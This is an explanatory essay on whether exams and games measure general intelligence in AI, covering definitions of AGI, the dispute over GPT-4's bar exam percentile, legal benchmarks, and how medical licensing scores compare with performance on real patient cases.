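# Video games and exams as tests of general intelligence in AI

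## What general intelligence means and how tests try to measure it

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and many now also take images as input. The best of them pass exams that people study for years to pass, but language models have often failed at simple video games that an ordinary adult learns in minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a passing score on the US bar exam in 2023. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that in March 2026 the leading models of four companies, with no special software to help them, scored below 1% on a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Scores on those games rose steeply later in the year.

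A person with this profile would be very odd, since someone who can pass the bar exam can normally work out a puzzle game too. The mismatch matters to the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do or learn the range of mental tasks that people can. Some people take the exam passes as a sign that AGI is close, and others take the failures at games as a sign that it is not. Who is right depends partly on how we define general intelligence, and partly on how much we can learn from a test score when the test taker is not a person.

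### Two definitions of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test data. The paper adapts tests that psychologists give to people to measure ten broad abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

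A bar exam draws on perhaps four of the ten abilities (knowledge, reading and writing, reasoning, and memory retrieval), so even on the breadth definition a pass is only a partial result. The total score can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with no ability to store new memories, and would then function like a person with amnesia. They also concede that weighting the abilities equally is one choice among many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, distinguishes the theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the weights, adapted tests and pass mark, which were chosen later. It says that anyone who uses these later choices to certify an AI should disclose them.

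The other definition is based on learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its amount of experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it had met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and spend the same time practicing unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Skill, in this view, is a product of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that this is the only correct definition, and he thinks "general" has a clear meaning only relative to the tasks that humans can handle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, later used the idea to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

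These definitions require different tests. To measure breadth, a tester needs a large battery of tasks, and for most of them it matters little how the system acquired its ability. To measure efficiency, a tester needs tasks that are new to both the system and the people who built it, and has to count the practice or moves the system used. A machine that held the contents of a good library but could never learn anything new would earn many points for breadth and close to none for efficiency. The reverse would be true of a bright ten-year-old. The definitions overlap somewhat, since the ten abilities in the first include on-the-spot reasoning and the storage of new memories. Those two abilities make up a fifth of the score for breadth but nearly all of the score for efficiency.

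### Why an exam works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary of these correlations from g as a real capacity in the mind that causes them. Psychologists still argue about whether such a capacity exists. An exam relies only on the correlations, because if abilities go together for any reason, the answers to a hundred questions give information about many skills the exam doesn't test.

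Chollet uses chess to explain why it is safe to infer general ability from skill in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability they used to learn it would also have let them learn many other things.

In *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, Roschelle describes how test makers usually check whether a narrow set of answers reflects a wider ability. They write a large bank of candidate questions, try them on a sample of people, and keep only those that separate stronger from weaker candidates. Then they compare scores on the new test with other measures of the same people's performance. If the measures agree, the test makers have grounds for inferring the wider ability from the answers. All the data in this procedure come from people.

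In an invented example, 200 adults sit a law exam and then spend twenty minutes on a puzzle game that none of them has seen before. Of the 100 who pass the exam, 80 finish the game. Of the 100 who fail, 40 finish it. Without the exam results, the best estimate of any one adult's chance of finishing is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Knowing that someone passed the exam raises that estimate to 80%, even though the exam contained no puzzles.

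Suppose ten language models now take the exam and all pass. The 80% figure can't be assumed to apply to them, because it comes from the 200 adults, none of whom learned law by reading a large part of the internet. If two of the ten models finish the game, the right figure for the models was 20%, and the only way to find that out was to let them play, however carefully the exam was written. The exam also couldn't have helped identify those two, since every model passed.

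### Why a machine needs fresh evidence

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, put the same point in the terms of measurement theory. A standard model of a test question is

X = α + λξ + ε

where X is the score on the question, ξ is the ability that the test is after, λ is the strength with which the score depends on that ability, α is a fixed offset and ε is noise. Test makers estimate α and λ from human answers. To carry the test over to a new group g, they need what psychologists call measurement invariance:

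F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

In words, test takers with the same ability have the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. Psychologists check whether this holds between, for example, native and non-native speakers of English. It may well not hold between people and language models. If a model has memorized the answer to a question, it gets the question right whatever its ability, so α is high and λ is close to zero. The same question may have measured ξ very well in law graduates.

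Besides memorizing answers, a machine can have a skill in other ways without the general ability a person would need for it. Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building their own knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores an enormous number of situations, each with a suitable response, and handles a new situation by using the response to the nearest stored one. With a dense enough sample of situations, such a table could play any video game well, but it would be useless at everything else.

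Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, conclude that passing the bar exam predicts that a human will be a competent lawyer, but for an AI measures only performance on the test. This conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. Without calibration on machines, we do not know how the exam relates to an AI's wider ability, but that does not show that the two are unrelated.

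There is some evidence that language models have a common general ability. Krakauer finds that their scores on different benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) correlate positively, much as people's test scores do. But the correlations could arise without a general ability. Human test takers are a sample from a natural population, whereas each language model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, so later models do better at everything. The models also share much of their training text, and their developers work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. The benchmarks he correlates consist of written questions, mathematics and programming, so they don't show whether a model that does well on them can also play an unfamiliar game.

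### What a game can demand that a written exam does not

A written exam gives the candidate the question, the rules and a description of what counts as an answer, but in many games the player has to find these out. The player has to explore, for example by opening a door to learn what is behind it, and sometimes loses a life or wastes a turn doing so. The player also has to learn unstated rules by pressing a button, seeing what changes, guessing how the game works and testing the guess.

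Games also unfold over time, which exam questions rarely do. A player who finds a key in the fifth hour will be stuck if they have forgotten the locked gate they saw in the first. Some games have a long horizon, meaning that success takes hundreds or thousands of linked steps. In these games, a goal such as finishing the game is little help in deciding what to do from one minute to the next. The player has to choose subgoals, such as earning money for a boat, and notice when one has become pointless. In games that run in real time, the action continues while the player thinks, so a good decision can fail because it comes two seconds late.

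Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GAMESTORE* that people design games as small versions of real activities, so all the games people could invent and enjoy would cover nearly every human skill, and a fair sample of them would test general intelligence. A single game may demand much less. Chess, for example, does not require players to discover the rules, work out the goal or explore hidden areas.

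Researchers also disagree about whether all of these demands belong in a test of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities and include reaction time in it. Chollet wants to exclude reaction time from tests that compare people with machines, because fast reactions give machines an advantage unrelated to intelligence. Language models have tended to be at a disadvantage instead, since a model may need many seconds to produce a single move.

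Chollet's 2019 paper criticizes AI researchers for treating victories at board games and video games as steps towards general intelligence. Developers who know the game in advance can prepare a system for it, as they can for an exam. He argues that a game tests the ability to learn only if it is new to both the system and its developers, and the score accounts for how much practice the system had. This seems right, and it makes a simple contrast between exams and games inadequate. A famous game with thousands of online guides may have more in common with a bar exam than with a game that nobody outside the testing team has seen.

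### What a score depends on

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about that ability. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics contest without calculators. The contest's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of the ability to do sums with awkward numbers.

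Contamination is the presence of test questions, solutions or game guides in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) stresses that this includes paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the questions. A search for exact copies can therefore miss it. The usual defence is a private test set, whose items the test makers keep unpublished, but this protection is incomplete. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that developers can generate millions of tasks similar to the public examples and train a model on them. If the hidden tasks are of the same type, this training prepares the model for them even though it has never seen them.

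A test is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum, and to one another, that it no longer separates them. Saturation is different from reaching human level. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that models can match people on a test and still differ measurably among themselves.

The human baseline is the human performance that testers compare a model's score with. It may come from casual volunteers or experts, and from the median player or the best one, so a model can look strong against one baseline and weak against another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and the conditions they worked under.

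A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides it into three procedures: one selects what the model sees at each turn, one acts on the model's reply and updates the state of the task, and one decides when to stop. In a game, the harness might send the model a screenshot and its earlier notes, turn its reply into button presses, and repeat until the game ends or the budget runs out. The score depends on both the model and the harness. If the harness pauses the game while the model thinks, the test no longer requires quick reactions, and if it files the model's notes and brings them back at the right moment, the model has less to remember. Two scores for the same model on the same game can therefore measure different abilities when they were obtained with different harnesses.

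## GPT-4 and the bar exam

In most US states, law graduates have to pass a bar exam before they can practice. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*. The model did much better than random guessing but trailed human test takers by about 17 percentage points. Bommarito and Katz thought a model might pass that part within 18 months.

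OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam as 298 out of 400, "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-3.5 scored 213, which OpenAI placed in the bottom 10%. Forbes headlined its story "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". The bar exam score became the best known of the exam results in the report.

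### How GPT-4 took the exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes people 12 hours over two days. Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six essays, and 80 from two performance tests. In each performance test, candidates receive a case file and a small library of legal sources and write a document that a junior lawyer might produce, such as a memo. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273 points.

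OpenAI left the test to a team from Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a legal technology center at Stanford. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. For the multiple-choice part, the team bought official questions from past exams and gave them to the model one at a time. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. It got 75.7% right, averaged over repeated runs, against 68% for the average student. It beat the student average in five of the seven subjects, with its best result in contracts (88.1%), and fell short in constitutional law and torts.

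The team used the July 2022 questions for the written parts. They gave the model each subquestion separately because it then wrote fuller answers. A law professor and a practicing attorney on the team agreed on grades by comparing the model's answers with "good" answers by real candidates, which state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is usually a passing grade. Its worst answers included mistakes about the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also get wrong. Its total score was 297 points, one fewer than in OpenAI's report.

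OpenAI also checked for contamination. It searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question and found no matches for the bar exam. Such a search misses reworded copies. It also doesn't account for a more basic difference, which is that people take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had absorbed a large amount of legal text in training.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

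A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on the group. OpenAI's report gives sources for the percentiles of other exams but none for the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez tried to find where the bar exam percentile came from. He had a law degree and was then a doctoral student in cognitive science at MIT.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. The only clue to the source of OpenAI's percentile was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentions a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration". Illinois published such charts until 2019 for a similar but not identical exam. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which fits OpenAI's claim. On its latest July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th.

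The months differ because most people first take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, Illinois had 284 first-time takers and 426 repeat takers. Nationally, repeat takers make up about 23% of the July group, and they score much lower than first-time takers.

The percentile for a given score depends on how many of the test takers are repeating the exam. Martínez estimates that 64% of first-time takers score below 300. Suppose that 95% of repeat takers do (an invented figure). Of 100 people in July, 77 are first-timers and 23 are repeaters, so about 49 + 22 = 71 of them score below 300. Of 100 people in February, 40 are first-timers and 60 are repeaters, so about 26 + 57 = 83 do. A score of 300 would therefore be at the 71st percentile in July and the 83rd in February. The real charts show a larger gap, from the 70th to the 90th, so February's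 first-time takers are probably also weaker than July's.

Martínez then estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time takers only. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Published data gave him a mean of 287.6 points. To get the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean μ, he used the pass mark x and first-time pass rate in New York:

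σ = (x − μ) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the score below which the failing share of candidates falls. His table implies a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than 62% of a normal distribution.

The last step was to leave out everyone who failed. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 69 people out of every 100. Of the 62 who scored below GPT-4, 31 are among those removed and 31 remain, and 31/69 is 45%. So the score that beat 90% of one group beat fewer than half of the people who passed. (The abstract of the paper gives 48%, which is the value in its table for a score of 300.)

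These are the percentiles that Martínez gives for GPT-4 in each group, with the essays and performance tests together in the last column:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

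GPT-4 looks weakest on the written parts, which are also closest to what lawyers do. But the 15th percentile estimate is somewhat uncertain. It assumes that essay scores have the same mean and spread as multiple-choice scores, and it leaves out everyone who scored below 135 on the written parts, although some of them passed the exam as a whole.

### Did GPT-4 really score 298?

Up to this point Martínez had accepted the 298 points without testing them. He then repeated the multiple-choice test with 50 runs and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the prompt only told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions with worked answers.

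He could not confirm the essay grades in the same way. Official graders train for the job, work from a detailed guide to each question, and grade 30 practice essays blind before they start, so that they apply the same standard. The two authors who graded GPT-4's essays did none of this, and they knew whose answers they were reading. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce official grading, but say they tried to be strict and that other reviewers who saw samples gave grades at least as high.

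A grading error would have to be very large, more than about 28 points, to turn GPT-4's pass into a fail. GPT-4 had about 158 points from the multiple-choice part, so it needed about 112 from the written parts to reach the passing score of 270, and the graders gave it 140. Its percentile is much more sensitive to grading errors. By Martínez's estimate, a written score just 9 points lower would put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile on the written parts among those who passed.

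### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of GPT-4's bar exam result may be claiming that the score was inflated, that the exam does not measure legal practice, or that legal skill does not show general ability. Each claim could be true without the others.

Martínez makes a strong case against the 90th percentile ranking, because he used a good approximation of the score distributions for a suitable comparison group. His case against the score of 298 is weaker, because he shows that the essay grading was unreliable but not that it was too generous. Showing that would require a blind regrading of the essays.

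GPT-4's percentile is irrelevant to the claim that the bar exam does not measure legal practice. Martínez gives several reasons to believe this claim. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and lawyers do not spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also gain little from scoring above the pass mark, so a high score may reflect extra study more than extra skill. This last reason also weakens his comparison with people who passed, since many of them may have stopped studying once they expected to pass. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give models real legal tasks and see whether those with better exam scores also do better work.

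Roschelle uses an analogy to show how someone can have knowledge without expertise. He once sat on a plane next to a housepainter who had learned physics from encyclopedias. The man could talk about almost any topic in physics, but he could not trace an answer back to basic principles as a physicist can. A test of short questions might not distinguish him from a physicist.

Even a perfect test of legal work would not show whether legal skill reflects general ability. Answering that requires results from the same models on tasks unrelated to law, preferably unfamiliar ones. In OpenAI's own report, GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, between the 6th and 12th on a high school mathematics contest, and between the 8th and 22nd on an advanced high school exam in English literature. A good bar score in 2023 was therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on other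 tasks, even other written exams.

Some of those gaps have since closed. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 98.7% on mathematics, though mathematics questions are also written tests.

### Later models and the case for the exam

People who think the exam result was meaningful can fairly reply to Martínez that the percentile dispute concerns a 2023 model whose successors pass easily. In March 2026, Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* reported a test on 200 questions of the type used in the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% correctly. People generally need around 60% on this part, along with adequate essays, to pass.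 Descrybe sells a competing legal product, so it had no reason to overstate these models' scores.

The national mean human score on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 out of 200 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026). GPT-4 had already scored about 157. Models are now so far ahead that it no longer matters much which group of candidates we compare them with.

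Results on other legal exams are mostly similar. The LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, mainly measures reasoning and reading. GPT-3.5 scored 149 on it and GPT-4 scored 163. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a perfect score, and five of the six leading models in the study answered more than 97% of over 1,000 questions correctly. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, which admits only the top third of candidates, but none passed the separate exam for judges and prosecutors. Other AI models graded the answers, so the results near the pass mark are less certain.

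Defenders of the exam can also point out that scores rose as models improved. On the multiple-choice part, Katz and colleagues measured 34.2% for an early version of GPT-3, 49.2% for ChatGPT and 75.7% for GPT-4. Martínez agrees that the last jump was real. He puts GPT-3.5 at only the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so his figures still show a rise of 60 percentile points.

I find this part of the reply convincing as far as it goes.

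Bar scores separated weak models from strong ones for several years. But later models improved on almost every test, so their scores would probably have risen in the same way on an exam that measured only legal knowledge. The bar exam no longer separates the best models from one another, and neither does LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks. On October 1, 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5 at 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. Vals AI calls the benchmark "largely saturated".

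### Tests built from legal work

Several companies now test models on tasks based on the work of law firms. Former lawyers from large firms wrote one set of these tasks, BigLaw Bench, for Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), each task has a prompt, usually some documents, and a rubric listing specific points a good answer should contain. In a sample of 30 tasks, 16 were on transactions and 14 on litigation. The cases are hypothetical, so even these tests only simulate legal work.

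Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark tests agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. The rubrics list the facts, conclusions, citations and arguments that an answer needs, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* (2026) gives scores on tasks that the company kept unpublished. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 7.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 5.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 4.2%, GPT-5.5 with 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 0.8%.

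Much of the gap between these numbers and a bar score of 90% may come from the scoring rule. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, and a task has 25 independent criteria, it will meet all of them on only about 7% of tasks (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07). Chen and colleagues report 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark in August 2026, which is so much higher that it almost certainly includes credit for partly correct answers. Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* reports average scores on 100 tasks of the kind that junior lawyers do, graded by legal experts. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had 78.7%, GPT-5 had 76.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 4.2% on another test of legal work, had 76.4%.

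Which rule is better depends on how people use the model. A three-quarters-right draft can save time for a partner who reviews every draft, but a single missed deadline or wrong citation may badly hurt a client who has no lawyer to check the work. Either way, the scores need a human baseline, because a junior lawyer's first draft would probably also miss a criterion or two on many tasks.

A Stanford study compared models with people at explaining law rather than practicing it. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that 16 professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then judged answers without knowing who had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time.

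Models do less well when a question depends on local detail. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* described a test of 23 models on ordinary people's civil legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. The Uniform Bar Exam would not reveal this weakness because it leaves out local law and services.

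## Medical licensing questions and real patients

Doctors in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practice on their own. Its questions have become the standard test of medical knowledge in language models, much as the bar exam did for law. Researchers can more easily find out whether scores predict performance in practice in medicine than in law, because hospitals keep detailed records and medical researchers routinely run controlled trials. Several groups have used such records and trials to check whether models that do well on exam questions also do well with patients.

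### From 37% to 96% on MedQA

Most researchers take the questions from MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected them from real and practice licensing exams publicly available online. The English part has 12,723 questions from US material. Some ask for a single fact, but others describe a patient in a long paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. In one example, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. The question gives his sexual and travel history, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and urine test results, then lists four possible causes. The correct answer is chlamydia.

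With four options per question, guessing gives a score of about 25%. The best system in 2020 searched medical textbooks for relevant passages, used them to choose an answer, and got 36.7% of the English questions right.

Since then the test has become very easy for models. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) gives results on 2,000 of the questions as of April 2026. GPT-3.5 scored 58.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 82.0% and GPT-4o 88.2%. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, still ranked first with 96.5%. The top ten models were within 0.64 points of one another, or about 13 questions. The sampling error on each score is about 0.4 points, so their order means little. Vals AI has stopped running new models on MedQA because it is saturated.

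Cohere's Command R+ is last in the table with 2.65%, about a tenth of what guessing would give. This score does not measure medical knowledge. Vals AI mentions that the model had trouble writing its answers in the required format.

MedQA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its questions in training. But models also do well on newer exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. All except Gemini did significantly worse on questions with images.

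### Comparing exam questions with patient records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public questions based on medical exams. Researchers have compared people's scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) with their later professional success. Alaa and colleagues argue that hospitals could run a similar check on models. Each hospital would compare a benchmark with its own patient records and publish only the result, so no patient data would have to leave the hospital.

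They tried this with MedQA and the records of a large academic medical center. For each question, they took the correct answer, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and searched for ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the assessment and treatment plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matching real cases, where it had no answer options to choose from. Their main measure was

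α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question)

Alaa and colleagues conclude that exam answers are poor predictors, because α is not much higher than a model's overall accuracy on real cases. But the overall figure already includes the cases that make up α. It is more informative to compare α with β, the accuracy on real cases after a *wrong* exam answer. The paper doesn't give β, but if all questions have equal weight, it follows from the other figures. With m for accuracy on MedQA and r for overall accuracy on real cases,

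r = mα + (1 − m)β

For the model PMY MedLlama, 0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25β, so β is about 0.09. The last column of this table lists β for all seven models.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases after a right exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
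| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

For five of the seven models, α is at least 0.17 higher than β, so a model's exam answers give some indication of which drugs and diagnoses it can handle in real notes. But exam scores don't help in choosing between models. Llama 3 was second from last on MedQA and first on the real cases, and the correlation between the two scores across the seven models is about −0.06.

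Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and GPT-4's low score on real cases is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer. The matching was also crude, since two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. Still, there are good reasons to expect accuracy to drop on real cases. Real notes contain many more medical details than exam questions, including many that are irrelevant to the decision and that an exam writer would leave out.

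More recent models seem to cope better with real records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of o1 on 76 real emergency department cases. Experts who did not know the source of each diagnosis rated 67% to 83% of o1's diagnoses as exact or very close, depending on the stage of the visit. The model did better than two experienced doctors at every stage. The cases and scoring differ from those of Alaa and colleagues, so the 67% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 28%.

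### Changing the answer options

If a model has learned to recognize typical exam answers, it should do worse when the familiar answer is missing. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with prompts that told them to reason step by step.

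DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine in the questions had not changed.

This goes a little too far. In the original version, a model only has to find the best of four options. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to be confident that three plausible options are all wrong. People would probably find that harder too, though the study didn't test them. But every model faced the same change in difficulty, so it can't explain why Llama lost 38 points and DeepSeek-R1 only 9. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were the study's two reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores fell considerably less than the other models' scores, though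 the size of each fall is uncertain because the test had only 68 questions.

Vals AI added to MedQA questions racial stereotypes about the patient that did not affect the correct answer. The accuracy of o1, which scored highest on the original questions, fell by a statistically significant amount for all five racial groups tested.

A rigid format can also make a model look worse than it is. One widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the test and found that accuracy rose by 6.4 points when models could respond in a more natural exchange. In the cases that models were prone to get wrong, many of the failures occurred because they had to choose A, B, C or D.

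### When patients do the asking

An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it. Someone has already talked to the patient, picked out what matters and put it into medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and such a summary the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking the patient questions, which is called taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history, before any examination or tests. That diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases.

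A team led by the University of Oxford studied what happens when members of the public have to close this gap themselves. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led *Measuring what Matters*, the review of benchmark validity. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. The team randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either one of three language models or any other method they liked, usually a search engine. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the hospital.

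Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. When the researchers gave the models the full medical scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in about 56%. People who used the same models identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in about 44%. People without a model identified the condition more often, in over 40% of cases.

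University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists several problems in the exchange between users and models. Users often did not know what information the model needed. The models gave very different answers to slightly different descriptions and often mixed good advice with bad, and users could not tell the two apart. According to Science News, some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

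Two of the participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and that they should rest in a dark room. A doctor would have asked the second person how quickly the headache came on.

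The participants were acting out scenarios. People who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, but they may also do worse because they are frightened or in pain.

### When the model does the asking

Newer tests are designed to include some of what the exam leaves out. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging the model's replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the average scores of leading models doubled within a year. But scores fell by a third when only the worst replies counted, and models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

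Stanford HAI also reports on written cases that required a plan for managing the patient. Experts scored the plans, and the median score was 86% for o1-preview (an early version of o1), 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors using GPT-4, and 34% for doctors with their usual resources.

Google built its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to interview patients. In earlier studies, AMIE matched or beat doctors in text chats with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on 100 real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment.

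AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any extra medical training. Its harness took it through five phases, from the patient's first complaint to a final round of questions. Throughout the chat, the system kept lists of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and used them to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarized what the patient had said so that the patient could correct it. The Oxford participants had no such help and had to decide for themselves what to mention.

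Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis as a possibility in 90% of cases, and among its top three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans as similar to the doctors' overall, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. After *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that the supervisors had corrected or added to as many as six chats.

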